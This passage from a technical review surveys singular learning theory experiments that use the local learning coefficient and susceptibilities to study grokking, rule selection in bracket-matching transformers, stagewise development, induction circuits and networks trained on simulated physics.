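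However, when Elliott and colleagues reduced the penalty for arriving late, networks in some settings went directly from the random policy to the optimal one. They did not show that a generalised posterior would switch at the same points, and they describe the relation between that posterior and gradient descent as an open problem.

The mouse was rewarded for reaching the cheese. The policy that matches this task has the highest LLC of the three and appears last, so if training stops early, the mouse heads for the corner. If the cheese is in the corner in every training episode, the mouse also learns to go to the corner, and it still goes there when the cheese is moved. Elliott and colleagues connect this with goal misgeneralisation, in which a system performs well in training but has learned to pursue something other than the intended goal.

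In the third stage of every run, after the network had learned to reach the cheese, the LLC gradually fell while the policy hardly changed. Training therefore seems to have moved each network towards a more degenerate implementation of nearly the same behaviour. The behaviour may not have been exactly the same, because the mouse often has more than one shortest route. The drift doesn't necessarily mean that training follows the posterior, since noise from random batches can cause a similar drift, as it does on the cross of the product model.

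### Solutions that fit the training data equally well

Networks that learn modular addition find two separate solutions. They first memorise the sums in the training set, and much later they abruptly start to answer new sums correctly. This delayed improvement is called grokking. Training loss is close to zero both before and after the change, so it cannot explain which solution the posterior prefers.

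In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) derive LLCs for a two-layer network that squares its hidden values. Each hidden unit has 3p weights, where p is the modulus. We can increase a unit's incoming weights and reduce its outgoing weights without changing the output, so only 3p − 1 directions affect the output. In a typical solution, each distinct unit therefore adds (3p − 1)/2 to the LLC until the total reaches a ceiling. For p = 7, a solution with four distinct units has an LLC of 40 and one with eight has an LLC of 80.

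Cullen and colleagues conclude that the generalising solution has a lower LLC than the memorising one and dominates the posterior. In this task, the more degenerate solution is the one that follows the rule behind the data. Their formulas assume generic solutions, and special arrangements of the weights can have lower LLCs. However, the estimated LLCs also changed around the time the networks began to generalise.

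The theory doesn't predict when the change will happen during training, because the dataset, and therefore the posterior, stays the same throughout. Cullen and colleagues attribute the timing to the optimiser. The LLC also falls during the change, whereas it rises in the staircases. If both solutions have the same loss, the two leading terms of the free energy don't favour the memorising solution at any sample size. Carroll and colleagues point out that the smaller terms can. For example, if the constants favoured memorising by 20 nats and its LLC were higher by 3, the posterior would switch to the other solution at about 790 examples.

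Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, get a different result with a bracket-matching task. They train transformers to judge whether strings of up to 40 parentheses are correctly nested. The training set contains 100,000 correctly nested strings and 100,000 incorrect ones. Every incorrect string has unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so strings like "))((" never appear.

Two rules therefore give the right answer on every training string. The nesting rule checks that each closing parenthesis has an earlier partner, while the counting rule only checks that there are as many opening parentheses as closing ones. The nesting rule rejects the excluded strings and the counting rule accepts them, so a network's accuracy on these strings shows which rule it has learned. Accuracy is close to 1 for a nesting network and close to 0 for a counting network.

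Wang and Murfet wanted to change which rule the networks learn without adding any strings that the two rules classify differently. They took three networks close to the nesting rule and three close to the counting rule. For each of 1,024 training strings, they estimated how giving that string more weight would change the LLC of each group. This quantity is called a susceptibility. They then looked for strings that affected the two groups differently, and found two recognisable types:

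- An "almost nested" string is correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, as in "(())))". Giving these strings more weight should raise the LLC of the nesting rule.
- An "almost equal" string has two more parentheses of one kind than of the other, and its closing parentheses tend to come early, as in "))(())". These strings should raise the LLC of the counting rule.

For one new dataset, they replaced 36,600 ordinary incorrect strings with two copies each of 18,300 generated almost nested strings. For the other, they removed 67,100 incorrect strings and added four copies each of 19,000 almost equal strings. Both rules reject all the added strings. They then trained 100 new networks on each dataset.

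| Training data | Mean accuracy on the excluded strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With almost nested strings | 0.004 |
| With almost equal strings | 0.497 |

On the original data, most networks learned the counting rule. With the almost nested strings, all 100 did. With the almost equal strings, more networks learned the nesting rule, but far from all of them.

Most networks trained on the original data learned to count, although the strings were labelled by whether they were correctly nested. Adding correctly labelled near-misses eliminated the nesting rule. These results do not show a preference for the correct rule. If the LLC explanation is right, networks tend to learn whichever rule the training strings make more degenerate, so a developer who wants the nesting rule has to choose strings that make it the more degenerate one.

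The evidence for the LLC explanation is mixed. Wang and Murfet measured the LLCs of 15 existing networks on all three datasets. As predicted, the almost nested strings raised the LLC of the nesting networks and hardly affected the counting networks. The almost equal strings should have raised the LLC of the counting networks, but they lowered it for all the networks, and most for the nesting ones. The gap between the two kinds of network still moved in the intended direction, but not for the predicted reason. Wang and Murfet suggest that their calculation, which assumes very small changes to the data, may not apply to changes this large.

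There was also no dataset with equally large changes chosen without regard to the LLC. The two sets of added strings had opposite effects, so altering the data can't alone explain the results. But near-misses could affect learning in other ways, such as by changing which rule gradient descent finds first.

The LLC estimates are useful mainly for comparison, because the term that keeps the sampler near its starting point was five times as strong as the weight on the loss. In a direction where K = w²/2, this gives an estimate of 0.08 instead of the correct 0.5. We can still use such estimates to tell whether one network's LLC has risen relative to another's, but not to calculate posterior odds from the free energy formula.

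Some networks trained on the original dataset learned to count, and others learned nesting. With 200,000 training strings and equal constants, an LLC difference of 1 would give posterior odds of 200,000 to 1, while odds of 3 to 1 would require a difference of only about 0.1. Either the two rules have almost equal LLCs on these data, or the constants nearly cancel the difference, or training depends on the LLC much more weakly than the posterior does. Wang and Murfet treat the link between training and the posterior as a hypothesis, and offer their results as further evidence for it.

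## Posterior measurements inside trained transformers

In language models, researchers estimate the degeneracy around the weights that training reached and compare it with structure they have found by other means. They use this approach because, unlike in the small-network experiments, they do not know the main competing solutions in advance.

### Stages of training

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked the LLC during the training of two transformers. The first is a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each. It learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text from the Pile, a large text collection. The second has about 50,000 parameters and learns the regression task that Carroll and colleagues studied, but with a new hidden list of weights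 for every sequence.

They smoothed each LLC curve and marked a boundary between stages wherever the curve levelled off. They then looked for changes in the network's behaviour and internal workings during each stage.

| Model | Training steps | Changes during the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Learns which tokens tend to follow the current one |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Starts to use token positions and learns common short sequences |
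| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and the network learns to use repetition |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learns to predict roughly zero whatever the context |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to infer the hidden weights from the context |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Improves on typical inputs and gets worse on unusually large ones |

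Each model also had a final stage in which they found no significant change.

Previous-token heads and induction heads work together in the induction circuit. For example, this model splits the name "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". When the name appears in a story, a previous-token head in the first layer records at "urs" that the token before it was "D". When "D" appears again, an induction head in the second layer finds the earlier "urs" and raises the probability that "urs" comes next.

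The boundaries were fairly reproducible. In five training runs of each model, the first four language stages and all five regression stages appeared every time, although the last language stage split further in three runs. However, most of these measurements come from the middle of training, when the network is unlikely to be at a local minimum of the loss. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates there by strongly restraining the sampler, but they say that why this works is an open problem. They also leave the causal link between degeneracy and development to future work, despite the word "Drives" in their title.

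These results alone don't show that the posterior can distinguish between implementations. The network's predictions usually changed along with its internal structure, so a change in the LLC could reflect either. The two late regression stages come closer to showing this, because many weights in the network's normalisation layers fell to zero while its performance on typical inputs improved only gradually. The LLC fell sharply in those stages, and Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the loss of these weights partly explains the drop.

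The same two stages are relevant to structural correctness because the rule that generated the regression data is known and holds for inputs of any size. As the LLC fell, the network got worse at inferring the regression weights from inputs with more than three times the usual variance. It became more degenerate and more accurate on typical data, but moved further from the true rule on large inputs, which were rare in training.

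### Coefficients for single heads

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, measured parts of the same language model separately. To measure one attention head, they let the sampler change only that head's weights and kept all the others fixed. They could also measure the loss on other data, such as computer code.

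The coefficients of the parts need not add up to the whole model's coefficient. In the product model, suppose *a* belongs to one head and *b* to another. At the centre of the cross, changing either alone leaves the predictions unchanged, so each head has a coefficient of 0, but the whole model has a coefficient of 1/2. A head's coefficient therefore depends on the weights of the other heads.

Wang and colleagues classified the heads independently of the LLC. They replaced each head's output with its average (a form of ablation) and looked at which predictions worsened most. Using these results and scores based on where the heads attend, they identified two previous-token heads, one head that attends mainly to the current token, two induction heads and eleven "multigram" heads, which help to predict common sequences of tokens that may have gaps.

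Wang and colleagues then used a standard clustering algorithm to group the heads by the shape of their LLC curves over training, and the groups matched the head types. They needed the whole curves because they could not confidently separate the heads using only the values at the end of training.

In the second layer, heads that had memorised more sequences tended to have higher LLCs, while heads that followed a simple rule, such as copying or matching brackets, had lower ones. The number of memorised sequences measures complexity independently of the posterior, so the pattern is evidence that a low LLC goes with simplicity in the ordinary sense. It doesn't show that the posterior favours the simpler heads, because the heads do different jobs and the network uses all of them.

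The two induction heads had nearly equal LLCs on ordinary text. On code, one had a clearly higher LLC, so Wang and colleagues predicted that it had specialised in patterns common in code. Ablation supported the prediction, since removing that head did more damage to the model's performance on repeated patterns containing punctuation and special characters.

The method also led Wang and colleagues to a circuit they had not known about. They measured the LLC on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can learn only fairly simple sequences. The LLCs of the first-layer multigram heads on this text fell from about step 6,500 onwards, which suggested that the heads were shifting from simple sequences to another task. One of these heads was completing words such as "transformation" at step 8,500, but by the end of training it was helping to close brackets. When the researchers disrupted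 the signals from the first-layer multigram heads to a bracket-matching head in the second layer, the network got worse at closing nested brackets.

### Simpler measurements

Wang and colleagues also detected some of this structure without singular learning theory, using the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the loss's curvature in every direction. For the language model, the trace changed at the first and third stage boundaries but not at the second. It also partly separated the types of head, though one second-layer induction head looked much like the multigram heads. The trace needs less tuning than the LLC, but it was noisier and gave inconclusive results on code.

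In the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues found that the trace and the largest curvatures missed three of the four boundaries. The LLC did better, although the first two boundaries were also clearly visible in the loss curve.

The trace and the estimated LLC may agree partly because of how the LLC was estimated. For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues used a restraint of γ = 100 and a weight on the loss, nβ, of about 22. For K = cw²/2, an estimator with these settings would give about 0.09 when c = 1, 0.34 when c = 10 and 0.48 when c = 100, although the correct value is always 1/2. The estimate therefore depends on curvature as well as degeneracy, and a difference between two heads could come from either.

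### Susceptibilities

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced the susceptibilities that Wang and Murfet later used to choose training strings. In general, a susceptibility is the rate at which a posterior average changes as one shifts the data distribution slightly. Let q be the training distribution and q′ another distribution, such as code. We replace a small share h of the training data with data from q′:

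q_h = (1 − h)·q + h·q′

For any quantity φ(w) that depends on the weights, let ⟨φ⟩_h be its average over the local posterior for q_h. The susceptibility of φ is

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩_h/dh, evaluated at h = 0

The posterior density contains the factor exp(−nβL_h(w)), where L_h is the loss on q_h. Since L_h equals L + h(L′ − L), where L′ is the loss on q′, differentiating gives

χ = −Cov(φ, L′ − L)

This covariance is over the posterior for the original data, so one can estimate the response to many shifts from a single set of samples, without retraining the network.

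Baker and colleagues studied one head by letting only that head's weights vary and taking φ to be the resulting rise in loss, L(w) − L(w*). The average rise is proportional to the head's estimated LLC, so they describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the LLC.

For example, suppose a head has a single weight, and moving it by w raises the loss by w²/2 on ordinary text and by w² on code. With nβ = 100 and no restraint, the average rise on ordinary text is 0.005. If code makes up a tenth of the data, the weight varies less under the posterior, and the average falls to about 0.0045. The susceptibility is −0.00005, which is negative because code confines the weight more tightly than ordinary text does.

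Baker and colleagues also calculated susceptibilities for single tokens, using the loss on one token in its context as L′. After subtracting each head's average, they took a negative value to mean that the head helps predict the token and a positive value to mean that the head suppresses it.

### Recovering the induction circuit

They applied this method to the 3-million-parameter language model, sampling 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets. For each layer, this gave a table with one row per token and one column per head. They then used principal component analysis to find the combinations of columns that account for the most variation.

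The first component accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. It had nearly equal weights on all the heads, and the researchers interpret it as reflecting how the network divides text into words. The second component accounted for only 1.83% and 0.39%, but its weights were positive on exactly the five heads that Wang and colleagues had assigned to the induction circuit and negative on the other eleven. The tokens at its two extremes were mostly repeated sequences and word endings.

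Because the first component is nearly uniform, the second has to give some heads positive weights and others negative ones, so the evidence is in which heads it groups together. A random division of eight heads into two groups would match the circuit with probability 1/127 in each layer, or about one in 16,000 in both. The second component also picked out the induction circuit in all four networks that Baker and colleagues trained from different starting points.

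A third component seemed related to bracket matching, though less clearly. The susceptibilities correlated only weakly with the effects of ablating the heads, so the method was not just repeating the measurements behind the original labels, which makes the agreement on the induction circuit more impressive. However, *Structural Inference* and the two earlier studies are not fully independent, because they share three authors and study the same small model.

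*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) extends the approach to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. It reports hundreds of patterns among 780,000 sets of susceptibilities, covering ordinary language, mathematics and code. It also finds this structure in models of other sizes.

These results support the claim that the posterior is sensitive to implementation. If the local posterior depended only on the network's predictions at the trained weights, there would be no reason for its shape in different heads to match what those heads do. But the results include no rival solution, so they can't show whether the posterior prefers this one. Testing that would require comparing the posterior probability around this network with that around a second network that makes the same predictions without this induction circuit.

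Nobody can check structural correctness in these language models either, because nobody has a full description of the process that produced the text. A novelist repeats "Dursley" because the story is still about the same family, but the induction circuit can copy the name without representing a family. Its success shows that the text contains repetition, but not how the novelist produced it.

### Networks trained on physical data

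In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on two simulated systems with known rules. The first is percolation on a 16×16 grid. The simulator fills each square with probability h and keeps the grid only if a connected path of filled squares runs from bottom to top. A transformer with 14.8 million parameters receives h and predicts the squares one at a time, starting from the bottom row. During training, h varied between 0.35 and 0.6.

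Here Hitchcock and colleagues could shift the data by changing h itself. They focused on critical squares, which must be filled for any path to reach the top, given the squares already seen. The susceptibility from the losses on these squares was positive at every h they tested and larger at lower h. They concluded that grids with low h are better for learning about percolation.

They tested this by retraining the network on different mixtures of h. They gave each network the lower half of a grid, let it complete the upper half, and measured the height of the tallest connected cluster. Networks trained mostly on low values of h learned to build tall clusters faster, as predicted.

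Hitchcock and colleagues also took the dot product of the loss gradient at each h with the loss gradient on critical squares. This simpler measurement gave a similar, consistent ranking of the values of h, though it separated them less cleanly and changed sign twice while the network was learning to percolate. Neither the loss alone nor the size of its gradient predicted the retraining result. One might have guessed that result without any of these measurements, since the path makes up a larger share of the filled squares when h is low.

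The second system is a box of 64 identical discs that fall under gravity and bounce off each other. When two discs overlap, the simulator pushes them apart with a spring-like force proportional to the overlap, and damping removes energy. A transformer with about 433,000 parameters predicts the discs' positions and speeds a short time later.

This system has no parameter like h, so Hitchcock and colleagues introduced one. They calculated the total collision force ψ(x) for each arrangement x and reweighted the data by e^(hψ(x)), so that raising h gives more weight to arrangements with strong collisions. The susceptibility for all the attention heads together was positive early in training and became negative just as the network's errors on colliding discs dropped rapidly. When they let all the network's weights vary, the susceptibility stayed flat.

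This matches the moment when the network learns to handle collisions, but it doesn't show that the network has learned the spring law. Hitchcock and colleagues chose ψ because they already knew the law, and the same change of sign could occur if the network approximated collisions in some other way. The role of the attention heads is unsurprising, since only they pass information between discs. Some of the physics is also built into the network, which predicts only an acceleration for each disc. A fixed formula adds gravity and updates the velocity and position.

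The percolation results have the same limitation. The researchers identified the critical squares from their knowledge of the rule, not from anything they found inside the network. On an infinite grid, percolation begins abruptly at h ≈ 0.593, which lies within the training range, but they saw nothing unusual in the susceptibilities near that value. They attribute this to the small grid, and they had not designed the experiments to look for an effect there.

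In both systems, the susceptibilities correspond to what the network has learned to do. Hitchcock and colleagues do not claim that the network's internal parts correspond to the physical laws. For the discs, one could test that stronger claim by checking whether the attention heads calculate the overlap between two discs and whether the predicted push is proportional to it. If several networks predicted equally well but only some used the overlap, comparing the posterior probability around each kind would also test whether the posterior favours the correct structure.
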